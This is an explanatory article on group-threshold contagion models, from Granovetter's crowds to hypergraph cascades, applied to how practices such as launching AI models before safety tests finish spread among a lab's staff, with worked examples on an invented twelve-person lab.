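# Group-threshold contagion as a model of how safety practices and unsafe norms spread among AI developers

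## The idea of a group threshold and where it comes from

Group-threshold contagion is a mathematical model of how a behaviour spreads among people who influence one another in groups, such as teams and committees. In the model, a group accepts a behaviour once a large enough share of its members follow it, and a person adopts the behaviour once enough of their groups accept it. The model's parts come from sociology and network science, where researchers have used them to think about riots, strikes, fashions and new technologies. They may also help explain how safe and unsafe practices spread within and between companies that build advanced AI systems.

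Suppose a nine-person launch team at such a company has a new AI model nearly ready, with two weeks of safety tests left to run, and must decide whether to release it before the tests finish. Launching early is a practice, meaning a repeated way of working that a person either follows or does not, and someone who currently follows it is an adopter. If one member is an adopter and argues for an early launch at every meeting, the other eight can put this down to temperament and keep waiting for the tests. If three members are adopters, someone has to defend waiting, and a colleague who was privately unsure has company on either side. Within a launch or two, the whole team may be releasing early, and the practice may have become a norm, something members expect of one another.

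The puzzle is why one person's example has no effect on a team, while three people's example changes what the whole team does. This can happen even if the third adopter is no more persuasive than the first. The threshold in this case is a third of the team, but it could be a quarter or a half.

### Thresholds in a crowd

The classic account of group thresholds is sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which defines a person's threshold as the proportion of a group that the person would have to see act before joining in. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks in the person's view. Granovetter's main example is a riot, because the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but the same reasoning applies to workers deciding whether to strike and bored listeners deciding whether to walk out of a lecture. People with a threshold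 of zero, whom Granovetter calls instigators, act even when nobody else does.

In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by a second person with threshold 2, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody joins. The average threshold has only moved from 49.5 to 49.51. Yet newspapers would describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them, which is why Granovetter warned that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". If AI companies work at all like this, a company where everyone launches early need not be full of careless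 people, and a company where nobody does may owe that to a single gap in its staff's thresholds.

To calculate the outcome in the example, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who have joined by step t. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops at the first value where F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried a less contrived crowd, with thresholds in a bell curve around an average of 25. When the standard deviation is small, at most about six of the 100 people end up rioting. Once it passes roughly 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100, even though the average threshold is still 25. Participation can jump like this even though each new participant adds the same amount of influence, because the process continues only if someone still holding back has a threshold that the current number of participants meets.

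A cascade may depend less on any one person's threshold than Granovetter's 1978 article suggests. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) point out that the article contained no empirical test and assumed that people know exactly when their threshold has been met. They replaced this on-off rule with a probability of joining that rises as participation nears a person's threshold, and they let participants drop out again. Even a little of this noise removed much of the sensitivity to one missing threshold, because someone with a threshold of 2 sometimes joins a step early and keeps the cascade going. Noise could also start a cascade in a group that had too few instigators to begin one. Macy and Evtushenko still accept Granovetter's central point that a cascade can stall far short of what most members would have liked. That point looks solid, much more so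 than the idea that one hire or one resignation decides a company's habits.

### From the crowd to the network

Granovetter's simple model assumes that everyone watches everyone else, which he says is often inappropriate. One of his remedies is to give friends' choices double weight. Without this weighting, someone with a threshold of 50% stays out of a riot when 48 people in a crowd of 100 have joined. But if that person has 20 friends in the crowd, and 15 of them are rioting, the weighted count becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins.

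*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts 2002) extends the idea of thresholds to a network, in which each person responds only to certain others, called neighbours. A person adopts once a given fraction of their neighbours have adopted. The sociologist Duncan Watts chose a fraction over a head count because the more signals a decision-maker receives, the less each one matters. An engineer with a threshold of one quarter will follow a single adopter if they pay attention to four colleagues, but will need three adopters if they pay attention to twelve. Watts simulated networks of 10,000 people, starting each time with one adopter, and found conditions in which nearly all of these small shocks died out but a rare one set off a cascade, a chain of adoptions reaching a large part of the population. The shock that sets off a cascade may look no different beforehand from those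 that die out.

Watts also stressed that under a threshold rule, one adopter's effect on a person depends on what that person's other neighbours are doing, whereas in standard disease models each infected contact is a separate chance of infection.

### Why one source may not be enough

In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) used that difference to distinguish two kinds of spread. In a simple contagion, such as a cold or news of a football score, contact with one adopter can be enough. A complex contagion requires contact with two or more adopters, and Centola and Macy argue that costly, risky or controversial behaviour often spreads this way.

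Several exposures are easy to confuse with several sources. If a carrier has a 10% chance of passing on an infection at each meeting, ten meetings with that carrier increase the chance to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In a complex contagion, ten meetings with the same colleague still count as one source, so a lone advocate of early launches can raise the subject every week without persuading anyone.

Centola and Macy give four reasons why people might wait for more than one source. They did not write about AI launches, so applying their reasons to the launch team is a modest extrapolation.

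- Strategic complementarity: the costs and benefits of joining depend on how many have already joined. The first engineer to approve an unfinished set of tests carries the blame alone if something goes wrong; the fifth shares it.
- Credibility: doctors in an early study hesitated over new treatments until they saw colleagues using them. One engineer who thinks the remaining tests are redundant may simply be mistaken, and three who think so are harder to dismiss.
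- Legitimacy: colleagues may shun an early adopter as a deviant, and this risk shrinks as adopters multiply.
- Emotional contagion: people in a gathering amplify one another's excitement, as a team might on hearing that a competitor is about to release.

News about a practice can therefore spread differently from the practice itself. One message each may be enough for everyone in the industry to learn within a day that a rival skipped its tests, but they may still need to see several respected colleagues skip tests before they do so too.

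Non-adopters count against adoption when a threshold is expressed as a share of neighbours, but have no effect when it is expressed as a number. In Centola and Macy's example, a threshold of one-eighth requires one adopter for a person with 8 neighbours and six for a person with 48. The share is probably the better measure for early launches, since each colleague who is seen still waiting for the tests gives others a reason to wait.

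There is field evidence of complex contagion. Centola's later handbook chapter, *Complex contagions*, describes how nearly three million Facebook users changed their profile picture to an equals sign within a week in March 2013, in support of same-sex marriage. The Facebook researchers Bogdan State and Lada Adamic compared this with the sharing of popular photos. People typically shared a photo after a single contact, but most changed their own picture only after several friends had done so. Centola also lists changes in workplace culture among complex contagions. That is plausible, but changing a profile picture is a much smaller commitment than deciding on a product launch, and coworkers, unlike Facebook friends, belong to a team with a manager.

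### From pairs to groups

The models discussed since Watts still rely on links between two people. A launch review fits these models poorly, because its members hear the same argument at the same time and watch one another react. *Simplicial models of social contagion* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2018) treats being persuaded by two neighbours separately as a different process from being persuaded in a group of three where the other two have already adopted.

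A graph consists of people and links, each of which joins exactly two people. A hypergraph consists of people and groups, also called hyperedges, which can have any number of members, m. The projected graph links every two people who share a group and discards the groups themselves.

A five-person example adapted from Battiston, Cencetti and colleagues (2020), in *Networks beyond pairwise interactions*, shows the loss. Ana, Ben and Chloe sit together on a launch review, so m = 3. Ana also works in a pair with Dan, Dan with Chloe, and Chloe with Eva. The projected graph has six links: Ana–Ben, Ben–Chloe, Ana–Chloe, Ana–Dan, Dan–Chloe and Chloe–Eva. Ana, Chloe and Dan form a triangle just like the one formed by the launch review. As Battiston and colleagues note, the links don't show whether those three also meet as a group.

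This can change the outcome. Suppose a group accepts early launching when half its members are adopters, and Ana is the only adopter. She is half of her pair with Dan, so the pair accepts. If Ana, Chloe and Dan instead met only as a trio, the six links would be the same, but Ana would be only a third of the group, so the trio would not accept.

The group-threshold idea has two stages. A group accepts a practice when the share of its members who have adopted it reaches the group threshold, θ. A person adopts the practice when the share of their groups that accept it reaches the personal threshold, φ. *A simple model of global cascades on random hypergraphs* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) sets out a model of this form for the spread of information, with communication channels as the groups. Its illustration has eight people in groups of five, two and three, with a group threshold of 45% and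 a personal threshold of 50%. Four people start as adopters. They make up half of the pair and two thirds of the trio, so both groups accept, but the group of five doesn't because only one fifth of its members are adopters. One non-adopter belongs to all three groups, sees two of them accept, and adopts. This raises the group of five to 40%, which is still below the threshold, so the spread stops. One more adopter there would have raised it to 60%, and its last two members, who belong to no other group, would have followed. Similarly, a new adopter on the launch team has no further effect if the team remains below its threshold, but may bring in everyone else if the team reaches it.

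Earlier models were more restrictive. Iacopini and colleagues let a group add its own pressure only when every other member had adopted, and required every subset of a group to count as a group too. They ran the model on records of face-to-face contact from a workplace, a conference, a hospital and a high school. When group pressure was strong, adoption jumped instead of climbing smoothly, and over a range of conditions the result depended on the initial number of adopters. Because adoption was simulated, the results show what the rule implies for realistic groups but not whether people follow it. In *Social contagion models on hypergraphs*, Ferraz de Arruda, Petri and Moreno (2019) removed both restrictions, allowing groups of any composition and a critical mass of adopters short of unanimity. Their hypothesis, still unconfirmed, is that single groups might each need 30–40% adopters while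 a population of overlapping groups tips at about 10%, which would reconcile some conflicting experiments.

Threshold-activated contagion is now an established part of the theory. Xie, He and colleagues (2026), in *Spreading Dynamics on Higher-Order Networks*, treat it as one of four main families of group-based spreading, and give project teams taking up new technology as an example of group influence. But the hypergraph may not always be necessary. Llabrés, Toral and colleagues (2026), in *Reducibility of higher-order to pairwise interactions*, proved that a broad class of models, in which a person responds to one group at a time, has an exact equivalent on an ordinary network with weighted links. Unless influence rises in proportion to the share of adopters, however, the weights depend on who has adopted so far, so a fixed map of who knows whom would not be enough.

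In their review *Contagion dynamics on higher-order networks*, Ferraz de Arruda, Aleta and Moreno (2024) judged that testing of contagion models of this kind against data or experiments "remains scant". The consequences of a given threshold rule follow mathematically and hold wherever the rule does. Field studies support the idea that people take up some behaviours only after encountering them from several sources, but it is a modelling assumption that a team has a threshold of its own and that its members weigh one team against another. Granovetter wrote about crowds, Watts about networks in general, and Iacopini and colleagues about contagion in offices, hospitals and schools; none of them fitted a model to the staff of an AI company. Using group thresholds to explain what those staff do is therefore a proposal, and testing it would require records of who belonged to which team and when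 each person took up or dropped the practice.

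## Describing a lab and choosing the adoption rule

Before using the group-threshold model to calculate anything about an AI company, a modeler has to decide what counts as following the practice, which groups influence their members, and what rule determines tomorrow's adopters from today's. The first two decisions probably cause more trouble than the mathematics, because the formulas still produce a result when the company is poorly described.

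### Defining the practice

"Launching early" is too loose a description for two people to apply consistently. Suppose a team gives a new model to 200 trial customers with two tests outstanding, and a week later rushes out a fix for a security hole without testing it at all. Observers might disagree about whether either of these is an early launch. A tighter definition would count a person as launching early if, at the latest release they had a say in, they approved giving the model to outside users before every test on the written list had a recorded result. It would exclude emergency security fixes. Two observers can then go through the same release records separately, compare their lists of adopters, and revise the wording if the lists differ.

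The definition is based on each person's approval because a release is a team action. If a nine-person team launches early over four objections, it has five adopters. Counting all nine would make the team look unanimous, leaving no variation for a threshold to explain. People who have not yet had a say in a release are neither adopters nor holdouts. It is safest to mark them as unknown and check whether counting them as adopters or as holdouts changes the result.

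People can follow a practice without approving of it, and they can be wrong about what their colleagues think. An engineer may sign off on an early release they consider a bad idea because everyone else seems comfortable with it. If most of the team is in that position, the practice can survive even though hardly anyone likes it, which social psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. A survey would therefore need to ask each member whether they signed off on the last early release, whether they think such releases are acceptable, and how many of their colleagues they believe consider them acceptable. The first question identifies the adopters, and the third comes closest to measuring a norm.

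Mixing up attitudes and actions can change the outcome. Suppose a group of five has a group threshold of 50%, so three adopters are enough and two are not. Two members have approved early releases, and a third has told a surveyor that they wouldn't mind one. The group accepts the practice if the analyst counts the third person as an adopter, but not if the analyst counts only what people have done.

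Colleagues can respond only to what they notice. A sign-off in a shared channel is easy to see, but marking a test as passed after glancing at half its output is not. If three people in a group of five do this and one does it unobserved, the other two members see only two adopters. For a partly hidden practice, the analyst should count only the visible adopters when deciding whether a group has reached its threshold, but count all adopters when measuring how far the practice has spread.

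Some practices are also easier to drop than others. Someone who approved one early release can insist on waiting before the next. A team that has dismantled its testing equipment, or let the people who ran it leave, can't resume testing as quickly. This affects the choice of rule, because some rules let adopters lapse and others make adoption permanent.

The model's result also depends on which behaviour the analyst treats as spreading. Suppose a group accepts early launching once 40% of its members have adopted it, so that waiting for the tests prevails only while more than 60% of members wait. If the analyst instead treats waiting as the practice that spreads and keeps the 40% threshold, a ten-person group split evenly between the two would accept waiting rather than early launching. Analysts usually avoid this ambiguity by defining the practice as the departure from what people currently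 do, since that is the behaviour they must be persuaded to adopt.

### Listing the groups

Each group in the model should be a set of people who influence one another about the practice being studied. An organisation chart is an obvious place to start looking for these groups, but it shows only who reports to whom. Other groups may form around launch reviews, chat channels and on-call rotations, in which engineers take turns responding to failures.

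Calvin French-Owen, an engineer at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, has described a company where an organization chart would have missed much of how people worked together. According to Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos*, French-Owen wrote that a handful of people would typically start a project "without asking permission", and that a team would form around it if it showed promise. Three or four prototypes of the coding assistant Codex were in circulation before the company decided to push for a launch. Each prototype presumably had its own small group, whose members could have picked up testing habits from one another before any chart listed them as a team. Nearly everything happened on the chat service Slack, and French-Owen received about ten emails while working there.

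OpenAI also grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in that year. In Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI’s Slack-driven evolution*, French-Owen says that growing this fast breaks reporting structures, among other things, and that some teams sprint all the time while others work steadily. This is one person's recollection of one company in 2024 and 2025, so it isn't a reliable guide to OpenAI's present groups. But it is a good reason to ask staff whose views they actually take into account before a launch.

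Mailing lists, group chats and task forces are groups by virtue of membership, as Xie and colleagues point out, and some of their members may never interact directly. A launch channel might have 300 members, of whom only ten ever post. If those ten are the only ones who favour early launches, adopters make up 3% of the channel, and with a threshold of 40% it will never accept the practice. The ten who post may be the real group, with everyone else as an audience. Access matters too, since French-Owen described separate Slack workspaces with layers of permissions, and two teams on the same corridor might not see each other's decisions.

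Members of an on-call rotation seldom meet all at once. Influence passes mainly when one engineer hands over to the next, so a series of pairs may describe the rotation better than one large group. Timing can also rule out influence. A launch group may last six weeks, and if an analyst merges a year of membership lists, someone who left in March will appear to influence someone who arrived in June.

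Activity records such as calendar invitations and code-review logs produce groups automatically, but they show only that people's names occurred together, not whether anyone influenced anyone else. *Multistability, intermittency and hybrid transitions in social contagion models on hypergraphs* (Ferraz de Arruda, Petri and colleagues, 2021) used Amazon reviews to see how its model behaves on an irregular, real structure. The data covered 1,106 customers in 694 groups, each consisting of people who had reviewed the same type of blues music within a month. This was reasonable for the paper's purpose, but the reviewers may never have noticed one another.

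They also produce far too many groups. LaRock and Lambiotte (2023), in *Encapsulation Structure and Dynamics in Hypergraphs*, treated the people on each email as a group and left out groups of more than 25. In messages from the energy company Enron, 143 people formed 1,512 different groups, and in a second email dataset, 979 people formed 25,008. The groups were heavily nested, because people on a large thread also had many smaller threads among themselves, mostly in twos and threes. In the second dataset, each group contained about 11 smaller ones on average.

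Nesting can distort the personal threshold, which is a share of a person's groups. Suppose an engineer belongs to a launch group that accepts early launching and a research team that does not, so half of the engineer's groups accept it. If the analyst lists the launch group's chat channel as a third group with the same members, the share rises to two thirds. An engineer with a personal threshold of 60% would then adopt only because the channel was counted separately. The analyst can avoid this by listing a meeting, its channel and its mailing list as one group if they carry the same influence among the same people, and separately only if each has its own influence.

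AI systems now take part in some of these groups. In *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor*, OpenAI reports that Codex reviews every internal pull request (a set of code changes submitted for approval). Whether such a reviewer counts as a group member depends on its role. If it blocks any release with missing tests, it acts as an outside constraint and is not modeled as a member. If it only comments, and engineers give its comments some weight, it resembles a colleague who never changes sides. Adding a reviewer that never adopts to a group of five with two adopters lowers the adopters' share from 40% to 33%. A company that gives the reviewer the same instructions everywhere could also change one member of every group at once by editing those instructions.

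### A lab with twelve people

A small invented lab makes the rules easier to compare. It has twelve people, numbered 1 to 12, in three groups of five:

- Serving team A, which runs the systems that deliver the model to customers: persons 1 to 5.
- Launch group B, which decides when to release: persons 4 to 8.
- Research team C: persons 8 to 12.

Persons 4 and 5 belong to both the serving team and the launch group. Person 8 belongs to the launch group and the research team, and is the only connection between the research team and everyone else. The other nine people each belong to one group.

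Three groups of five contain 30 pairs of people, but the projected graph has 29 links, because persons 4 and 5 share two groups and the graph links them once. Person 8 has eight neighbours, persons 4 and 5 have seven each, and everyone else has four.

Most differences between adoption rules show up in how they treat person 8. Suppose person 8 is still waiting for the tests and has four colleagues who launch early. They could be 4, 5, 6 and 7, who are everyone else in the launch group, or 4 and 5 from the launch group and 9 and 10 from research. Person 8 knows four adopters in either case, but it is not obvious that both cases should have the same effect.

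### Four adoption rules

#### The critical-mass rule

In the rule that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues use, a group does nothing until it has enough adopters, and then it can bring in all its remaining members together. If T is the number of adopters in a group of m people, the condition is

T ≥ ⌈θm⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole person. Once the group meets this condition, its remaining members adopt together at a rate λ, which means after a random delay that averages 1/λ. Meanwhile each adopter in the lab lapses at a rate δ. If lapses take the group back below its threshold before the delay is over, the pending adoption is off.

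With a group threshold of 50%, the launch group needs three adopters. Suppose it has exactly three, λ is 1 per month, and each adopter lapses at a rate of 0.1 per month. Ignoring the other groups, the chance that the last two members adopt before anyone lapses is 1/(1 + 3 × 0.1), or about 77%. If adopters lapsed ten times as fast, it would be 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. A single lapse would put a group that has only just reached its threshold back below it. A fourth adopter would help a good deal, because the group could then lose one and still have the three it needs.

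The rule fits a team that discusses a matter and leaves the meeting with a shared way of working. A variant in *Efficient Gillespie algorithms for spreading phenomena in large and heterogeneous higher-order networks* (2025) seems more natural for habits that people pick up one at a time. Once the group has its critical mass, each remaining member adopts independently at a set rate. *A unified framework for identifying influential nodes in hypergraphs* (2025) has a version that works in steps, more like a calendar of meetings. At each step, one group is chosen at random, and if it has enough adopters, its remaining members adopt with a set probability. In that paper's simulations, people who drop the practice never resume it. That might suit engineers who stop launching early after one such launch goes badly wrong, but most working habits are easier to fall back into.

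The critical-mass rule has no personal threshold. Once the launch group has enough adopters, it puts pressure on person 8 regardless of what the research team does, and the pressure increases if the research team also passes its threshold. An analyst who uses this rule for people who take their research colleagues' reluctance seriously will overestimate how easily a practice spreads between parts of the company. Under this rule, if every adopter happens to lapse, no one is left to restart the practice, so it returns only if somebody reintroduces it from outside.

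#### The two-threshold rule

The rule of Chen and colleagues gives person 8's other group a say. Let x be the number of adopters in a group of m people, and let y be the number of accepting groups among the k groups to which a person belongs. Then

a group accepts when x/m ≥ θ, and a person adopts when y/k ≥ φ.

Adopters never lapse, and groups never withdraw their acceptance. The process stops when no further group or person meets the condition.

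With both thresholds at 50%, person 8 adopts if the four adopters are the other members of the launch group. That group is then at 80% and accepts. The research team is at zero and does not accept, but person 8 needs only one of the two groups to accept. If the adopters are split evenly between the groups, each group is at 40%, neither accepts, and person 8 does not adopt yet. Different thresholds can reverse this. With a group threshold of 40% and a personal threshold of 100%, person 8 needs both groups to accept. Both accept if the adopters are split evenly, but only the launch group accepts if all four adopters are in it.

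In small groups, different percentages can amount to the same assumption. A group of five needs three adopters at any threshold above 40% and up to 60%, so it makes no difference whether the threshold is 45% or 60%. The nine people with a single group adopt as soon as it accepts, whatever their personal threshold φ is, provided it is above zero. The value of φ therefore matters only for persons 4, 5 and 8, who need one accepting group if φ is at most 50% and both if it is higher. An analyst of a lab like this one needs to know whether people in two groups will follow one against the other, and those people could probably say so in an interview.

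Because nobody drops the practice after adopting it, and an extra adopter never makes adoption harder, the same people end up adopting it whatever order the groups meet in. In *An Approximate-Master-Equation Formulation of the Watts Threshold Model on Hypergraphs*, Keating, Goh and Porter (2025) developed a version in which people and groups reconsider at random times instead of all at once, and it ended with almost exactly the same share of adopters as the original. Their version also lets thresholds vary with the size of a group and the number of groups a person belongs to, which would be useful if, for example, large review boards were slower to accept a practice than small teams.

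The two-threshold rule fits people who ask what each of their groups regards as normal. It fits less well when a practice never becomes a group matter, because nobody discusses it or because people simply watch one another work.

#### The pooled rule

For that kind of copying, Xu, He and Zhang (2022), in *Dynamics of the threshold model on hypergraphs*, offer a simpler rule. A person looks at everyone with whom they share at least one group, counts each of these neighbours once, and adopts when

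a/κ ≥ φ,

where κ is the number of neighbours and a is the number of them who are adopters. Here φ is a share of people, whereas in the two-threshold rule it is a share of groups. Adoption is again permanent.

Person 8 has eight neighbours, four of whom are adopters, so with a threshold of 50% person 8 adopts in both cases. The rule does not distinguish the cases because it is Watts's network rule applied to the projected graph, which records who shares a group with whom but not the groups themselves. Chen and colleagues object that the rule leaves out a stage, because a new idea has to become established within a group before members weigh that group against their others.

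Whether the missing stage matters depends on the practice. Engineers' habits in documenting experiments may well spread by pooled observation, since anyone can open a colleague's files and no committee discusses documentation. An early launch seems less likely to spread this way, because people argue about launches in meetings.

Pooling also gives large groups a lot of weight. Suppose the research team had 40 members instead of five. Person 8 would have 39 neighbours in research and four in the launch group, so even if all four launched early, only 4 of the 43 neighbours, or about 9%, would be adopters. Under the two-threshold rule, the launch group would still count as one of person 8's two groups. If person 8 spends most of the week preparing launches, the pooled rule badly understates the launch group's influence, but if that group meets for only half an hour a month, giving it half the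 weight is a bigger mistake than pooling.

#### The smooth rule

Nothing guarantees that there is a sharp threshold in the first place. St-Onge, Iacopini and colleagues (2021), in *Influential groups for seeding and sustaining nonlinear contagion in heterogeneous hypergraphs*, let each group with i adopters act on each of its remaining members at the rate

λi^ν,

and add up the rates from all of a person's groups. Adopters lapse at a constant rate. The exponent ν (the Greek letter nu) controls how adopters combine. At ν = 1 each additional adopter contributes the same amount, as in an ordinary disease model. Above 1 adopters reinforce one another, so that with ν = 2 two adopters have four times the effect of one, and three have nine times. Below 1 each additional adopter contributes less than the one before.

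If all four adopters are in the launch group, person 8 adopts at a rate of λ × 4^ν. If they are split evenly between the two groups, the rate is 2 × λ × 2^ν. With ν = 1, both rates are 4λ. With ν = 2, they are 16λ and 8λ, so concentrating the adopters in one group doubles the rate. With ν = 0.5, they are 2λ and about 2.8λ, so splitting the adopters gives the higher rate.

In their review of contagion models, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues describe another curve, in which influence rises with each adopter up to a cap and then stays level. This curve might suit a practice where the third advocate adds nothing to what the first two have said.

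The main practical difference from a threshold is that a lone adopter always has some effect. If ν = 2 and λ = 0.02 per week, one persistent adopter in the launch group has about a 65% chance of winning over any particular colleague within a year, even without help from other adopters. With three adopters, the rate is 0.18 per week and the average wait is under six weeks. Under the critical-mass rule with a threshold of three, a lone adopter would never convert anyone. An analyst who assumes a threshold where the real response is smooth will therefore dismiss isolated advocates as harmless, and one who makes the opposite mistake will expect steady progress from a campaign too small to succeed.

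A group's average response can look smooth even when each member has a sharp threshold. If four holdouts need one, two, three and four adopters respectively, their average response rises in equal steps as the number of adopters goes from one to four. St-Onge and colleagues cite a related result. Suppose each person adopts after receiving a fixed dose of influence, but people spend very unequal amounts of time in the group, with most staying briefly and a few staying very long. The chance of adopting then follows i^ν, with an exponent that depends on how unequal the times are. A launch group in which some members attend every meeting and others attend occasionally could behave like this. To find a threshold in such a group, someone would have to follow individuals and record how much influence each one received.

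The table shows how the four rules treat person 8 at the moment when four colleagues are adopters.

| Rule | All four in the launch group | Two in the launch group, two in research |
|---|---|---|
| Critical mass, θ = 50% | Adopts after a random delay, unless lapses intervene | No pressure to adopt |
| Two thresholds, θ = 50% and φ = 50% | Adopts | Does not adopt |
| Pooled, φ = 50% | Adopts | Adopts |
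| Smooth, ν = 2 | Adopts at rate 16λ | Adopts at rate 8λ |

### Counting heads or shares

The smooth rule above depends on the number of adopters, not their share of the group, so one adopter has the same effect on each colleague in a group of 40 as in a pair. St-Onge and colleagues chose this to isolate the effect of the number of adopters, and note that a factor for group size would be easy to add. The three threshold rules above use shares instead.

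A head count is the right choice when holdouts can't cancel what adopters contribute. If company policy lets any two managers approve a release, two willing managers are enough whether the review board has five members or fifteen. In most arguments about whether a model is ready, holdouts' objections carry some weight, so a share remains the better measure for early launches.

The effect of hiring depends on whether a group's threshold is a share of its members or a number of adopters. A group of five with two adopters is at 40%. If a sixth person joins who prefers to wait, the share falls to 33%, and a group with a 40% threshold that would have accepted the practice before the hire no longer does, although nobody has changed their mind. With a threshold of two adopters, the newcomer makes no difference. A manager who assumes the threshold is a share might therefore add cautious people to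 a launch group to keep it below the threshold, but this would not help if the threshold were actually a number of adopters. The new members would also have to arrive before the group accepts, because acceptance is permanent under the two-threshold rule.

A smaller source of error is whether the count includes the person deciding. In the launch group, two adopters make up 40% of the five members but 50% of a holdout's four colleagues. Chen and colleagues count the whole group, and Xu and colleagues leave out the person deciding. If a survey finds that people join in when half of their colleagues have done so, the whole-group threshold for a group of five is 40%. Entering 50% instead would raise the requirement from two adopters to three. The discrepancy nearly disappears in a group of 40, but launch decisions tend to involve small groups.

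### A default rule

The two-threshold rule is the most sensible default for early launches and similar practices, though this is a judgement about plausibility. People discuss such practices in groups, and those who belong to several groups have to reconcile the groups' views. Neither the critical-mass rule nor the pooled rule represents this. The two-threshold rule also needs only two numbers, and anyone can work through it by hand for a lab of twelve people.

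The default rule has two weaknesses. It assumes that adopters never lapse, so it gives the furthest a practice could spread with the given thresholds and starting adopters, and a real practice may stop short of that or fade later. It also counts any two adopters in a group the same, whether or not they meet elsewhere. Under LaRock and Lambiotte's threshold rule, a group becomes active only when enough of the groups one person smaller inside it are already active, so adopters count for more if they also meet among themselves. The default rule gives persons 4 and 5 the same 40% as persons 5 and 7, even though 4 and 5 also see each other in the serving team and can agree on a position before the launch group meets. Persons 5 and 7 have no other group in common, so each may arrive not knowing that the other will speak up.

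Some cases call for a different rule from the start. An analyst who wants to know whether early launching would die out after a bad incident needs a rule that lets adopters lapse, which means the critical-mass rule or the smooth one. If interviews suggest that people copy individuals and pay little attention to what any team has agreed, the pooled rule is simpler and probably more accurate. If lone advocates keep winning colleagues over one at a time, the groups don't need a critical mass, and the smooth rule describes them better.

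## Calculating whether the practice takes hold

Working through the two-threshold rule by hand is practical for a lab of twelve people but not for a company of thousands. But if the company's staff join groups more or less at random, a short probability calculation gives a similar answer.

### The twelve-person lab by hand

Suppose the group threshold θ is 40% and the personal threshold φ is 50%. Each group of five accepts early launching once it has two adopters, and persons 4, 5 and 8 each adopt it once one of their two groups accepts it.

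If persons 1 and 2, both on serving team A, start launching early, the practice spreads for two rounds and then stops.

| Round | Serving team A | Launch group B | Research team C | New adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 5, accepts | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 2 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5, accepts | 0 of 5 | 6, 7 and 8 |
| 3 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5, does not accept | Nobody |

Launching early spreads from the serving team to the launch group because persons 4 and 5 belong to both, and two adopters are enough to meet the launch group's threshold. It does not spread through research because only person 8 connects that group to the launch group, and one adopter among five members is too few. In the end, 8 of the lab's 12 people launch early.

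If persons 1 and 9 start instead, they convince nobody. Each is a lone adopter in a group that needs two.

The lab has 66 possible pairs of starters. In 37 of them, the two people share no group, and the practice spreads no further. Another 19 pairs share the serving team or the launch group, and all of these end with the same eight adopters. In the last 10 pairs, both people are in research. The practice spreads to the rest of their team but stops at five adopters, because person 8 is only one fifth of the launch group. A manager who knows only that two people have begun launching early therefore can't predict whether the lab will end up with two, five or eight adopters. No pair reaches everyone, but persons 1, 2 and 9 together would. Persons 1 and 9 alone would spread the practice to no one else, but once person 8 has joined, person 9 is the second adopter in research.

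Raising the personal threshold to 100% limits the first run to three adopters, including the two people who started the practice. Persons 1 and 2 still bring the serving team to its threshold, and person 3 adopts. Persons 4 and 5 now need both of their groups to accept the practice, but the launch group has no adopters, so neither person adopts.

At a personal threshold of 100%, the spread always ends after one round, whatever the size of the company. People adopt only after all their groups have accepted, so their adoption cannot push any further group over its threshold. An analyst should therefore probably estimate φ before putting much effort into estimating θ.

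### When one adopter is enough

A single starter cannot spread the practice in the twelve-person lab, because every group needs two adopters. With smaller groups or lower thresholds, one person might be enough. Chen and colleagues worked out when this is possible in a large population whose members join groups at random.

A group is vulnerable if one adopter is enough for it to accept, which means that 1/m is at least θ. A person is vulnerable if one accepting group is enough, which means that 1/k is at least φ, where k is the number of groups the person belongs to. A cascade that starts with one person must first spread through vulnerable groups and people, because the others don't yet have enough adopters or accepting groups around them.

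Chen and colleagues use generating functions for the derivation, but counting gives the same result. Suppose that everyone belongs to k groups, that every group has m members, and that all of them are vulnerable. One member brings the practice into a group, and the group passes it to the other m − 1. Each of those people also belongs to k − 1 other groups and carries the practice into them. Each accepting group therefore leads to (k − 1)(m − 1) more, and the chain keeps growing if

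(k − 1)(m − 1) > 1.

Below 1, the chain dies out after a few steps.

Real groups differ in size, and some people belong to more groups than others. A practice is more likely to enter a group with many members, since each of them might bring it in, so the average has to weight groups by their size. It has to weight people by their number of groups for the same reason. This gives the general condition:

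[Σ k(k − 1)ρₖpₖ / ⟨k⟩] × [Σ m(m − 1)βₘqₘ / ⟨m⟩] > 1.

Here pₖ is the share of people who belong to k groups, qₘ is the share of groups with m members, and ⟨k⟩ and ⟨m⟩ are the averages. The factor ρₖ is 1 for vulnerable people and 0 for everyone else, and βₘ is likewise 1 for vulnerable groups and 0 for all others.

Suppose everyone in a population belongs to two groups, φ is 50% and θ is 25%. In groups of four, one adopter is 25% of the group, so every group is vulnerable and (2 − 1)(4 − 1) is 3. The starter's two groups bring in six people, whose other groups bring in 18, whose other groups bring in 54. In groups of eight, one adopter is 12.5% of the group, so no group is vulnerable and the practice never gets past the starter. The product (2 − 1)(8 − 1) therefore doesn't apply, although its value of 7 looks more favourable to a cascade.

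A tiny change in θ can therefore change the answer. For groups averaging two members, Chen and colleagues calculated the range of conditions in which one person can start a cascade. Raising θ from 0.25 to 0.251 shrank that range sharply, because groups of four stopped being vulnerable. A survey estimate of "about a quarter" is too imprecise to separate those values, so an analyst should run the calculation on both sides of such a boundary. Chen and colleagues also found that cascades became possible over a wider range of conditions when personal thresholds varied around the same average, much as in Granovetter's crowds.

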